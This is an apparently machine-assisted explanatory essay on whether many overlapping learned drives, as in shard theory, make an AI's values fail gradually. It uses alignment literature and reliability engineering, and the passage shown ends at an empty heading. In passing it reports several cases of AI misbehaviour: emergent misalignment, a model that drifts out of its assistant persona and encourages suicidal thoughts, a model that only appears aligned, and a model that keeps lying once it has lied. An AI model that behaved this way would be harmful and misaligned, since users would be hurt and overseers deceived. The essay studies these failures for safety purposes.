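# Do many overlapping learned drives make an AI's values fail softly?

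## What it means for a model's values to fail softly

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers in the field worry about whether a system will keep behaving well when users bring it a problem unlike any in its training, or when a developer trains it further for a new purpose. Its conduct might get slightly worse, or it might collapse. Some writers on alignment expect the milder outcome because they think training leaves a model with many overlapping drives, each active in certain contexts. They argue that a single disturbance is unlikely to disable all of these drives, so the model's values fail softly.

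### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine the model's output for a given input. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly, each time in the direction that would have reduced the model's latest errors.

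*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers train a language model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, and it learns to predict how a text continues. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document in almost any voice. In fine-tuning, developers train that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores rather than from examples to copy. A human rater or an automatic check scores each output the model produces, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

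A model's weights stay fixed after training stops, so a model that talks to a million people uses the same weights for all of them. Its behavior differs between conversations because the text it is given differs, and because most systems choose words with a little randomness.

### One ranking or many drives

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) use a minimal definition of a model's values, counting any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence its answer to a subjective question. They judge this from the answers and make no claim about the model's internals. They selected 308,210 conversations that involved more than facts from one week of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, then used separate Claude runs to label the values the models expressed. This produced a list of 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations,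 while three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Many values were specific to particular settings, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice or "historical accuracy" in questions about disputed events.

A long list of labels for a model's behavior is weak evidence about what produces that behavior. Behavior that takes three thousand labels to describe could have three thousand internal causes or only a handful, and there are two competing views of what those causes are.

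A single ranking of outcomes might guide everything a model does. Suppose a model can compare any two outcomes (completeness) and its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity). We can then assign each outcome in a finite list a number, its utility *U*, so that *U*(*x*) > *U*(*y*) exactly when the model prefers *x* to *y*. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a ranking in 23 language models. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer in pairs drawn from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better, and in the largest, preferences ran in a circle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. If a single ranking does steer a system, one mistake in that ranking can affect every choice the system makes.

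The other picture starts from drives, which are learned influences on what a model does that become active in certain contexts. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built an account of values on this idea, called shard theory, in which a drive is a shard and its small parts are subshards. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives a human example in its short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system fires, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as "tell a joke", gain strength. Later the friend's presence alone inclines the person to spend time with them. A simple shard may amount to a reflex, while a large one made of many subshards may do something closer to planning. An agent's values are the whole collection of its shards. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope for the podcast AXRP in 2023, contrasted coherent optimisation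 of a utility function with a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

The two views can be compatible, because a model that resolves conflicts among its drives well enough would behave much as if it followed a single ranking. Shard theorists allow for this. The practical question is therefore how close present models come to a single ranking, and the later evidence is more mixed than Mazeika and colleagues suggest.

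Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the same set and wrote each in seven versions, ranked from least to most worth choosing. A coherent chooser should pick a better version over a fixed alternative at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 followed this order in 41.3% of the comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and in 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions (54.1% and 74.3%), so coherence did not simply increase with model size. The test is strict, since a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure.

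A model's values can also shift with context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues gave five models the same choices within different writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of categories stayed stable, but finer exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count for one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Answers can vary even when the context stays the same. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave differing answers across five identical runs to more than half of the queries in an emoji-prediction task, while their answers to mathematical problems stayed steady.

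All this counts against a single, strictly fixed ranking, but it gives shard theory only modest support. Many separate drives would produce context-dependent choices, but so would one unified system that reads the context and adjusts. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and the early statements of shard theory don't include a way to locate a shard inside a network.

### The shape of a failure

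Let *d* be the size of some disturbance and *G*(*d*) the share of a fixed set of test cases in which the model still acts well. In soft failure, also called graceful degradation, *G* declines gradually as *d* grows. In hard failure, *G* stays near its starting value up to some threshold and then loses most of that value within a narrow range of *d*. For example, a model that starts with 98 good cases in 100 and loses about five with each further step in *d* fails softly, while one that still has 97 at step six but only 10 at step seven fails hard.

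Up to step six, the second model does better than the first, by 97 cases to 68. Softness describes the shape of the decline, and it is useful mostly because it gives warning. Someone who tests the first model occasionally will notice its values declining while some of them can still be saved.

The unit chosen for a curve's horizontal axis can make a sudden drop look gradual. Averaging can have the same effect. If each of 100 test cases fails suddenly, but at widely separated points, their average declines gradually. People who think many drives make values fail softly would reasonably count this as soft failure, but it depends entirely on the breaking points being spread out.

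The disturbance can be one of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. One is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it meets later. The weights don't change, so every drive that training produced is still there, but in a strange situation the right one may not activate, or the wrong one may. When the model is back in a familiar situation, in a fresh conversation, it behaves as it did before.

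A weight change alters the model itself, through further training or damage, so it is present wherever the model is used. Many computations share the same weights, so a change made for one purpose can also disturb computations that serve others. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow subject leads to harmful behavior on many subjects.

People who argue for soft failure usually have distribution shift in mind, where the model meets something new and enough of its drives still apply. Most of the relevant experiments alter the model's weights instead. One practical reason is that experimenters can count training steps or deleted connections but have no agreed scale for how strange a situation is. But a model could cope well with strange situations and badly with retraining, or the reverse, so applying a result about one disturbance to the other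 requires further argument.

### Failing rarely and failing mildly

Suppose that after some disturbance, one model answers 80 of 100 questions well and 20 appallingly, while a second answers all 100 passably, each a bit more vaguely or carelessly than it should. If a good answer scores 1, a passable one 0.8 and an appalling one 0, both models average 0.8. But a hospital would clearly prefer the second model, because none of its answers are appalling.

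Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, which lets us distinguish failing rarely from failing mildly. The expected harm per answer is *H*(*d*) = *p*(*d*) × *s*(*d*), where *d* is the size of the disturbance, *p* is the chance of a bad answer, and *s* is how bad such answers are on average. As the disturbance grows, a model fails rarely if *p* stays low and mildly if *s* stays low. The model with 20 appalling answers may have declined smoothly to that point, in which case its failure is soft in the sense of the curve but not mild.

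A rare failure also becomes more likely to happen at least once as a model takes more steps. A person who asks the first model one question runs a 20% risk. An agent that takes ten steps, each with an independent 20% chance of going badly wrong, avoids disaster about 11% of the time. If the chance is 1% per step, a hundred steps lead to at least one disaster in 63% of runs.

The distribution of bad answers also matters. The model might fail on the same 20 questions every time, or on any question one time in five. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by running a task repeatedly and splitting the error into bias, which recurs across runs, and variance, which differs between them. How the split changed with model size depended on the experiment. They think the overall pattern suggests a future in which AIs occasionally cause industrial accidents more than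 one in which they consistently pursue a wrong goal. For a user, consistent failure on one subject can be worse than occasional failure on every subject, because asking again does not help.

A model can also score well on average after losing the drives that matter most. Huang and colleagues found that Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of conversations, usually when the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage rules. A model that lost whatever produces that resistance, and nothing else, would behave as before in about 97 out of 100 conversations.

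### Personas

A persona is the character a language model presents and acts from. Pretraining on human writing lets a model play many characters, and later training makes the helpful assistant its default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies how firmly models stay in that default persona, and its method shows what a persona direction is.

While a model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues had three open models answer the same questions in 275 roles, including a ghost, a pirate and a consultant. They averaged the activations for each role and for the models' default manner. Subtracting the average over the roles from the default average gives a direction in this space, and the position of a model's current activations along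 it indicates how assistant-like the model is being. A direction that tracks which kind of character the model is expressing is called a persona direction, and several together form a persona subspace. This subspace can be fairly small, since between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among the roles.

Moving a model's activations along the arrow changes its behavior. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end as a model wrote, it took on other identities more readily, and when they pushed the other way, it was more reliably helpful and harmless. A model can also move along the arrow without anyone altering its internals. In a long exchange with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end and finished by encouraging suicidal thoughts. Its weights never changed, so the conversation caused the shift. Holding the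 activations within their normal range countered it.

These results come from mid-sized models, and the persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. But a persona is an obvious candidate for something many drives share. If honesty, caution about harm and concern for the user all depend on the model staying in character as the assistant, a change of persona would affect all three, whereas it would leave most of them intact if each works regardless of character.

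A model's values fail softly if its good conduct declines gradually and mildly when its situation or its weights change. Having many overlapping drives might make a model fail this way, or the drives might all depend on something shared and fail together if it fails.

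## The argument from many overlapping drives

Turner set out the argument most fully in 2022, using the example of a person who values candy. By this he means only that the person has drives toward candy. He claims that such a value can lose many of its parts and still be recognisably the same value.

### The candy example

Turner imagines the value as a few thousand subshards, laid down by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over a lifetime. He writes three of them out as rules, with made-up thresholds:

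- If the person is looking at something they recognise as candy, they grab it.
- If their hunger is above 50 and their sugar level below 6, and the plan they are forming could get them candy, they make getting candy a subgoal.
- If they hear the word "candy" and their hunger is above 20, they salivate.

He then supposes that someone tampers with the value by deleting a bunch of the subshards, or by making some of them stronger or weaker. They might also replace a trigger with another common one, so that the person salivates at a hunger of 14, or on hearing "sweets". In each case, Turner says, the person probably still values candy. Someone who lost the salivation rule would hardly notice.

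He applies the same reasoning to an AI that values diamonds. Suppose one of its drives is a rule to adjust a plan whenever that would easily yield more diamonds. On this view, if that rule weakens, the AI loses one habit. It stops making those adjustments, but it doesn't necessarily go on to build a world without diamonds.

Turner says this holds only if the person keeps the core concept. If someone replaced "candy" with "flower" throughout the person's mind, the rules would still run, and the person would eat flowers when hungry. The concept needn't be exact, since two people can have somewhat different ideas of candy and both value it. The value must also have a strong enough influence in enough situations, and those situations have to come up. Turner also mentions how the value affects the person's thinking about their own mind, but sets this factor aside as more complicated and uncertain.

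Turner also counts the rarity of bad situations as a source of robustness, because an AI's values don't have to be fine in every situation. He imagines an otherwise kind man who becomes abusive whenever he and his wife stay in one particular vacation home. Turner expects the man to stay away if he knows this about himself. But although this failure is rare, it isn't mild, because the man's general kindness doesn't protect his wife while they are there. Turner also quotes Charles Foster's caution that a drive learned in one context may not activate in another where people want it.

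All of this is a thought experiment, and its setup makes it easy for the value to survive. Turner doesn't say how many subshards make "a bunch", and his replacement triggers are all common ones. His test for survival is also loose, because the three rules produce different behavior. A person who lost every rule like the second would still take candy from a bowl but would never plan a trip to buy some, and we might still say that they value candy. That loss hardly matters for candy, but a model that reacted to a danger in front of it and no longer planned around dangers would have lost something important, even if we could still say that it valued safety.

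### Values that overlap without matching

Turner makes a related point about two people who care about school. One cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and forgets some quizzes because of an absorbing physics book. Despite their different values, both will probably get good grades and learn a lot.

Pope gives a more general picture, starting from how training works on a network. Suppose developers reward a three-layer model for manipulating people, solving math problems and helping people. If each layer handled only one of these tasks, and training adjusted only the layer responsible, each layer would acquire its own values and the model's behavior would be a compromise among them. Real training is much noisier, and real layers specialise much less. Pope therefore expects a continuous spread of value-carrying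 computations inside the network, with shards as the dense regions.

On this view, a value is a distribution with no single true version, just as a bell curve has no one true sample. When people reflect on what they value and get a slightly different answer each time, they are drawing different samples from that distribution. An AI's distribution could then overlap with a person's to an important degree. If each side instead held a short list of exact values, alignment would seem to require a near-perfect match between the lists.

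Pope doesn't offer a measure of overlap, but a standard one is the area shared by two bell curves. If the AI's version of a value and the person's version are curves of equal width, they share 62% of their area when their peaks are one standard deviation apart (the usual unit for a curve's width), 32% at two, and 13% at three. The overlap shrinks gradually, so if good conduct were proportional to overlap, it would decline softly. But nothing guarantees that it is proportional. The part outside the overlap might contain minor matters of taste, or whatever keeps the AI from hurting people.

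On AXRP, Pope gave a reason to expect an AI's values to partly match human values even in respects that nobody thought to specify. A photograph reproduces the look of a painting more exactly than a second painter can, but the painter's copy also partly matches the original's brushstroke texture or paint smell, which the photograph doesn't match at all. Pope hopes that an AI that forms its values by a process like the human one will similarly match, in part, aspects of human values that people can't yet name. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that leaving out a single value, such as boredom, could ruin the outcome.

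Pope discusses how closely an AI's values resemble a person's, while Turner considers how much change a single agent's value can withstand. The two claims are connected because a damaged value is an imperfect copy of the original, so if small mismatches are harmless, small amounts of damage should be too.

Pope also considers what happens to values when an agent's circumstances or understanding change. People who learn quantum mechanics gradually add a new way of describing the world without abandoning their everyday view, and their existing values usually adapt. But he also describes situations, such as choosing a charity, in which existing drives guide a person poorly. An agent can therefore lack a suitable drive for an unfamiliar situation even when all its drives are intact. In such a situation, a person may adopt a new principle, such as utilitarianism, and find that it also applies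 to matters their older drives already handled. Pope expects something like a negotiation between the old drives and the new principle.

### The premises

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* splits the theory into separate claims and assesses them individually, and the argument for soft failure benefits from the same treatment. Turner and Pope don't lay it out in this form, but their examples suggest the following steps:

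1. A trained agent's values consist of many drives, each active in certain contexts.
2. Several of these drives protect the same thing.
3. A disturbance, whether a strange situation or a change to the weights, disables only some of them.
4. The drives that remain still control what the agent does.
5. Therefore the agent's good conduct declines gradually as the disturbance grows.

Premise 1 is the central claim of shard theorists. They also claim that people learn their values during their lives instead of inheriting them ready-made. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* tentatively accepts this, noting that people value many things that didn't exist when humans evolved, such as photographs of their past. Nobody can count shards, though, because there is no general way to locate them. Turner later reported evidence of several situational drives in a network trained to solve mazes,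 but those drives are quite different from a language model's concern for honesty.

Premise 2 is built into the candy example, which has thousands of rules about one thing. There is some reason to expect it elsewhere too, because one reward can strengthen several drives. In CHAI's example of the smiling friend, the reward could strengthen both the decision to see the friend and the decision to tell a joke.

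Pope's account on AXRP suggests another source of overlap. He thinks people's values affect both which plans come to mind and which one they choose. Someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building will first think of firefighters rescuing her. They are unlikely to consider a plan in which the building explodes and throws her body clear, and they would reject it if they did. If both stages protect the mother, one can still protect her if the other fails. This makes premise 2 plausible for people, but it doesn't establish that training duplicates the values developers most want a model to keep.

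The argument needs premise 3, but Turner doesn't state it. He stipulates that someone deletes a bunch of subshards and leaves the rest, and whether real disturbances work like that is a question for experiment. His condition about the core concept describes a disturbance that works differently. Replacing "candy" with "flower" deletes no rules, but it redirects every rule that uses the concept.

Turner also accepted a version of this worry when a reader suggested that strengthening the candy drive might abruptly make it attractive to kill all humans and take their candy. He replied that he expected abrupt changes as the strengths of drives vary, and he called them a key source of danger. He added that many other disturbances cause no such change, and that he wanted to understand which ones do. His position is therefore more cautious than premise 3, which treats partial damage as the normal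 case.

Premise 4 needs an account of how drives combine, but shard theory doesn't specify how much weight each drive has or how an agent settles conflicts between them. A drive can survive intact and still be outweighed by others. In well-known experiments on obedience, ordinary people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. According to shard theory, the setting strongly activated their drives toward deference. They presumably still disliked hurting people, but that dislike no longer controlled what they did.

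The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises hold, because behavior can fail abruptly when drives are lost gradually. Suppose an AI has 100 equally strong drives, of which 60 favor acting well and 40 favor acting badly, and the stronger side decides. If we remove the good drives one at a time, the first 19 losses don't change the behavior, the twentieth produces a tie, and the twenty-first reverses the behavior.

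A gradual decline therefore also requires the margins to differ between situations, so that the breaking points are spread out. That seems plausible for a model that handles a wide range of requests, but having many drives doesn't ensure it. If training stops strengthening good behavior once it is good enough to earn the reward, many of the margins could be similarly thin and run out at around the same time.

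### Does the argument need shards?

Turner was arguing against a design in which one part of an AI grades plans and another part searches for the plan with the highest grade. He compares a child who cares about working hard with a child who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. For the second child to behave well, his mother has to judge every plan he can imagine correctly, so a single flaw in her judgment could make him behave badly. Turner thinks an agent's own values don't have to meet this standard, because the agent uses them to guide its search and doesn't search for plans that exploit their flaws.

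Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied that a grader could tolerate lost parts just as well. He imagined a grader with a billion learned patterns, each with its own grade, that judges a plan by taking a weighted average of all the grades. Removing a few patterns probably wouldn't change how the grader works.

A short calculation supports him. Let the grades run from 0 to 1, and suppose that on the full average plan A leads plan B by *L*. Now delete patterns that carry a share *δ* of the total weight, and rescale the rest so that their weights again add up to 1. If A's lead among the deleted patterns was *m*, its new lead is

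*L*′ = (*L* − *δm*) / (1 − *δ*)

Since *m* can't be more than 1, the choice can flip only if *L* was smaller than *δ*. For example, deleting 1% of the weight can reverse only those choices in which A led by less than 0.01.

The same formula applies to drives that vote on plans, if their votes are simply added together. The result depends only on the share of the total weight that the deletion removes, so even a billion patterns give no protection against an event that removes half the weight. The formula also assumes that the remaining patterns keep their grades, which would be false if the event changed a concept they all use.

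After a later discussion with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He objected to an agent whose only goal is to find the plan it would rate as most fun, not to a person who considers five plans for a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. This clarifies what Turner meant by a grader but doesn't affect Byrnes's point about lost parts. Any system that pools many contributions can tolerate losing a few, so a model could fail softly even if shard theory were wrong about how its values formed. Finding that a model tolerates such losses would therefore be weak evidence for shard theory.

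Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that removing one piece of a value won't destroy it. He thought the difficulty came earlier, when developers instil the value. They might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an AI for producing them, which would give it a drive toward pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later cover the universe in clear quartz. Redundancy preserves mistaken drives as well as intended ones, so this AI could lose many of its drives and still make quartz.

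Turner grants part of this. He rejects the idea that an AI's values must withstand every plan that could exploit them, but he finds it plausible that how well an AI treats people depends sensitively on many details of how its good drives influence its decisions. He thinks those details might be very hard to get right. If so, a change too small to remove a value could still matter a great deal to the people it affects.

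### One well-learned concept

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth gives a different reason for some optimism about ordinary training. He estimates a roughly 10% chance that AI will turn out aligned if developers continue with deep learning and keep whatever seems to work.

A tree is a very complicated object, but networks trained to predict their data often represent "tree" in a simple way, such as the activity of one neuron or a direction in the activity of a few. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk make no difference to someone across a field, so a system with limited capacity does well to ignore them. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will also end up with a simple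 representation of human values.

Later training has to make use of that representation. Developers train the model on data about what people want, which is always an imperfect stand-in for what people value. The model could do well on this data either by relying on the concept of human values it already has or by modelling how people produced the data, including their errors. For the plan to work, the data must be good enough to point toward the concept but too noisy for the model to work out the process behind it. Wentworth says there may be no such level of data quality. He gives the step a 10–20% chance of working, assuming the representation exists. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, which fits his overall figure.

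This case rests on one concept rather than many drives, and it requires the model to aim at that concept and not at something that merely resembles it in training. The result is closer to all-or-nothing than to soft failure. If the plan works, Wentworth says, the AI pursues a basically correct model of human values. The main failure he expects is an AI that has learned to look as if it does what people want. He doesn't expect this sort of alignment to stay reliable as systems become more capable, and his long-term estimate is about half his short-term one. He hopes the first aligned AI would help develop better methods for its successors.

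He later clarified that he is fairly confident the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about human values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does.

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that human values are fairly simple to represent, and that a model learns them almost automatically because people write about them so much. Like Wentworth's argument, this is about how easily a model comes to understand human values. It doesn't establish how many separate drives would act on that understanding, or what would happen if some of them stopped working.

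Both arguments depend on the agent's concepts. Shard theorists expect most drives to attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world, and Turner's candy value survives only if the concept of candy stays roughly the same. A concept that a model constantly needs for prediction may be hard to dislodge, which would help his case. But even thousands of drives can fail together if they refer to the same concept. If further training changed what a model treats as harm, it could redirect every drive that depends on that concept without removing any of them.

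## When extra drives are backups, and when they fail together

Extra drives make a model more reliable only if they can substitute for one another. Suppose someone asks a model to write an email that tricks pensioners into revealing their passwords. The model might refuse because it recognises a familiar fraud, dislikes deceiving people, or cares what happens to the pensioners. If any one of these drives is enough to produce a refusal, the model has redundancy, because the other two are backups.

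A second model shows plurality, with one drive toward honesty, one toward protecting privacy, and one toward asking before it deletes files. If it loses the third, the files are unprotected, even if the model is still honest. Both models have three drives, so we can't tell the two kinds apart by counting drives.

Lists of a model's values, such as the one Huang and colleagues compiled for Claude, mostly show how many different things the model appears to care about, not how many drives are behind each. Turner's candy example is the opposite case, with thousands of drives toward one thing.

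### Ten drives

Reliability theory, which engineers use to predict when systems with many parts will fail, shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a model has ten drives and a disturbance disables each of them with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so losing one drive doesn't make losing another more likely.

If one surviving drive is enough, the model fails only when all ten do, which has a probability of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the model needs all ten, it fails when any one does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65.

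There are also cases in between. The probability that exactly *j* of the ten drives fail is *C*(10, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(10−*j*), where *C*(10, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* drives from ten. Adding up the cases in which too few drives survive gives these results:

| Drives the model needs, out of ten | Probability that it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000001 |
| 5 | 0.00015 |
| 8 | 0.07 |
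| 9 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.65 |

A real model probably has some of each structure, with several things worth protecting and one or more drives protecting each. If ten things matter and each has a single drive, the probability of losing at least one is again 0.65. With two drives for each, it falls to about 0.10, and with three, to about 0.01.

But the backups have to cover everything that matters. Suppose nine of the ten things have ten drives each, and the last has only one. This model has 91 drives and a 10% chance of losing something that matters, while the model with three drives behind everything has only 30 drives and a 1% chance. If training gives a model hundreds of drives toward politeness and one toward leaving its own oversight alone, the politeness drives can't replace the oversight drive if it fails.

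### Does a good future need every part of human value?

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats some parts of human value as essential to a good future. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done either. A third has every human value except valuing conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure the third is possible.

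He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though he doesn't claim this of every dimension. *In Praise of Boredom* lists the most important ones as sympathy, boredom and consciousness. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a page on the forum where much of this debate took place, compares the idea to dialling a phone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

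The phone number is a stricter case than Yudkowsky's own, because it needs all ten digits. If only three values were essential, and each depended on one drive with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one of those values would be 27%.

A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but Yudkowsky argues that avoiding this takes only limited exploration, not boredom. He says most minds that maximise something would explore for as long as it helped, then repeat the best option they had found. He adds that a mind that has lost a value has no reason to repair the loss.

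We can put the disagreement about fragility into numbers by scoring a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten values. A future that scores 0 on boredom and 1 on everything else is worth 0.9 if its overall worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. With the product, a future that scores 0.95 on all ten values is still worth 0.95^10, or about 0.60. So even if the essential values multiply, leaving one out completely is far worse than getting all of them slightly wrong.

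Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made a closely related point in reply to the fragility argument. She noted that its examples involve someone writing down a description of human values and forgetting an item, which she compared to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Modern machine learning systems make different errors, and one that has learned faces imperfectly usually still produces something very like a face. She guessed that values learned from data would likewise be slightly off in many places, and that much less would be lost than when an item is forgotten.

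One weakness of the face example is that a system that produces typical faces isn't trying to find the image that scores highest on its measure of "face". When researchers adjust an image to make part of a network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noisy, unrecognizable patterns. If an AI searches hard for whatever best fits its idea of a good future, we should ask what its highest-scoring future looks like, and we can't learn much about that from a typical good one.

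Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks the lesson people take from Yudkowsky is that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to produce a worthless outcome. The best formal argument he has found for this is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Slightly wrong values and the right ones may rank ordinary options in nearly the same order, but that agreement may break down across the much larger set of options that a powerful optimiser searches. The option that scores highest on the wrong values could then be no better, by the right ones, than an option picked at random.

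Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that it would apply to differences between people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. If small differences in values ruin everything under extreme optimisation, many people's ideal futures would be worthless to each other. One can accept that conclusion or take it as a sign that some differences matter much less than the argument suggests.

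He has also noted that the usual example of an AI that wants only paperclips may make fragility look more general than it is, because the claim is about values slightly different from human ones, and wanting only paperclips is very different. An AI with somewhat distorted ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty fits the claim better, and it's much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its behavior became terrible.

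John Wentworth questioned what "slightly" means here. Two descriptions of human values might seem close to a person and be far apart in the way an AI represents the world. He offered a toy model in which some future *w*\* is the best one possible. Near it, the loss from moving a distance *x*ᵢ along direction *i* is roughly

loss ≈ ½ (*λ*₁*x*₁² + *λ*₂*x*₂² + …)

where each *λ*ᵢ measures how much people care about that direction. A move of 0.1 costs 0.01 where *λ* is 2, but it costs 1 where *λ* is 200. If an AI's mistakes, and the options open to it, vary only in directions where *λ* is near zero, almost nothing is lost. Wentworth said the model has a very long list of problems, but it explains how two equally small errors can have very different costs.

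Turner, reviewing the same debate, argued that whether value is fragile depends on which change is made, to which system, and how that system then affects the future. A small change to an AI's goal may be disastrous if the AI maximises as hard as it can, but may hardly matter if it optimises more mildly.

Grace also replied that an AI's mistakes may be permanent if it suddenly takes over the world. If it instead gradually becomes a larger part of the economy, people can keep modifying it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct its values faster than its influence grows. She noted that laws and social pressures already restrain many individuals and companies whose aims conflict with broad human interests. The minds Yudkowsky imagines have no one outside them to make repairs. Gradual failure is much more useful when repair is possible, because people have time to act on the warning.

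None of this shows how likely a model is to lose an essential value. Yudkowsky describes the damage if one is missing, and redundancy affects the chance that it goes missing. Both views could be right if every essential value had several working backups.

### One cause, many failures

The calculations so far, including the figure of one in ten billion, assume that drives fail independently. Engineers learned to distrust this assumption because backup parts often fail for the same reason. Marvin Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment at the Norwegian university NTNU. Each sensor can break on its own, but if they share a pipe connection, solids that block it will disable both. A technician who calibrates one sensor wrongly may also make the same mistake with the other.

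Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several parts failed together. In the first case, the solids are the root cause and the shared pipe connection is the coupling factor. He says one finds coupling factors by looking for similarities between the parts, such as the same design, software, location or maintenance staff.

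The beta-factor model is a common way to calculate the effect. It divides each part's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause, and β (beta) is the fraction with a shared cause. If each drive fails with a small probability *q*, the shared cause strikes with probability *βq* and disables every drive. Each drive also fails independently with probability (1 − *β*)*q*. The probability that all *n* drives fail is then approximately

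*P* ≈ *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]^*n*

If a tenth of each drive's failures come from the shared cause, then for the same ten drives with *q* = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.00000000003. The total is about 0.01, a hundred million times higher than before, although each drive is still about as reliable as it was.

Adding drives shrinks only the second term. Two drives give a total of about 0.018, and three give 0.011. Adding more, even thousands, barely lowers the probability further. Two fully independent drives would fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would protect a model as well as these ten do. A large number of subshards is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, unless we also know how much they share.

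If all ten drives are necessary, the shared cause slightly reduces the risk. The probability of losing at least one drive falls from 65% to about 61%, because some failures that would have happened in different runs now happen in the same one. Shared causes are a problem for redundancy in particular, because a backup helps only if it survives the event that disabled the original.

If drives fail independently, a developer who finds that one has stopped working has no reason to suspect the other nine. In the beta-factor model, which includes failures with a shared cause, the probability that all the others have failed too is β, or 10% in this example. The developer should therefore test the rest, even if the first failure looked minor.

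The size of β for an AI's drives is unknown. Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, that produces values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Its roughly 40 questions cover factors such as physical separation, different technologies and different maintenance staff. Even if β were 1%, the probability of all ten drives failing would be about 0.001, ten million times what it would be if they failed independently.

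We have little reason to expect a language model's drives to back each other up as reliably as well-separated sensors do. The same training process shapes all the drives, they use overlapping weights, and many of them may depend on the same concepts. The assistant persona may be another coupling factor. But similarity only makes a shared failure possible, and some event still has to trigger it. Two sensors in the same room will both fail in a flood only if the room floods. A developer would therefore want to know which events actually disrupt many of a model's drives at once.

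The beta-factor model is also too pessimistic in some cases, because it assumes that a failure affects either one part or all of them. Rausand describes several gas detectors in a room that becomes humid. The humidity makes all of them more likely to fail, but they will usually fail at different times, possibly far apart. Someone who inspects them regularly could replace the first before the last one fails.

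A small change to the calculation allows for such partial failures. Suppose a shared event still occurs with probability 0.01, but now disables each of the ten drives with probability *r*, independently of the others. Leaving aside failures from other causes, the probability that all ten fail is 0.01 × *r*^10. If *r* is 1, this is 0.01, as before. If *r* is 0.9, it's about 0.0035, and if *r* is 0.5, it's about 0.00001. An event that reaches every drive can leave redundancy largely intact if it disables only about half of them. An experiment on a real model therefore needs to measure how many drives survive a shared cause, as well as find the cause.

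Failures can also spread without a shared cause. In a cascade, one part fails and shifts its load to its neighbours, which then fail too. Language models may be vulnerable to something similar because they read their own earlier words. A model that has told one lie in a conversation must either admit it or keep lying, which makes honest behaviour harder for its remaining drives toward honesty to produce than it was at the start.

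### When redundancy makes failure sharper

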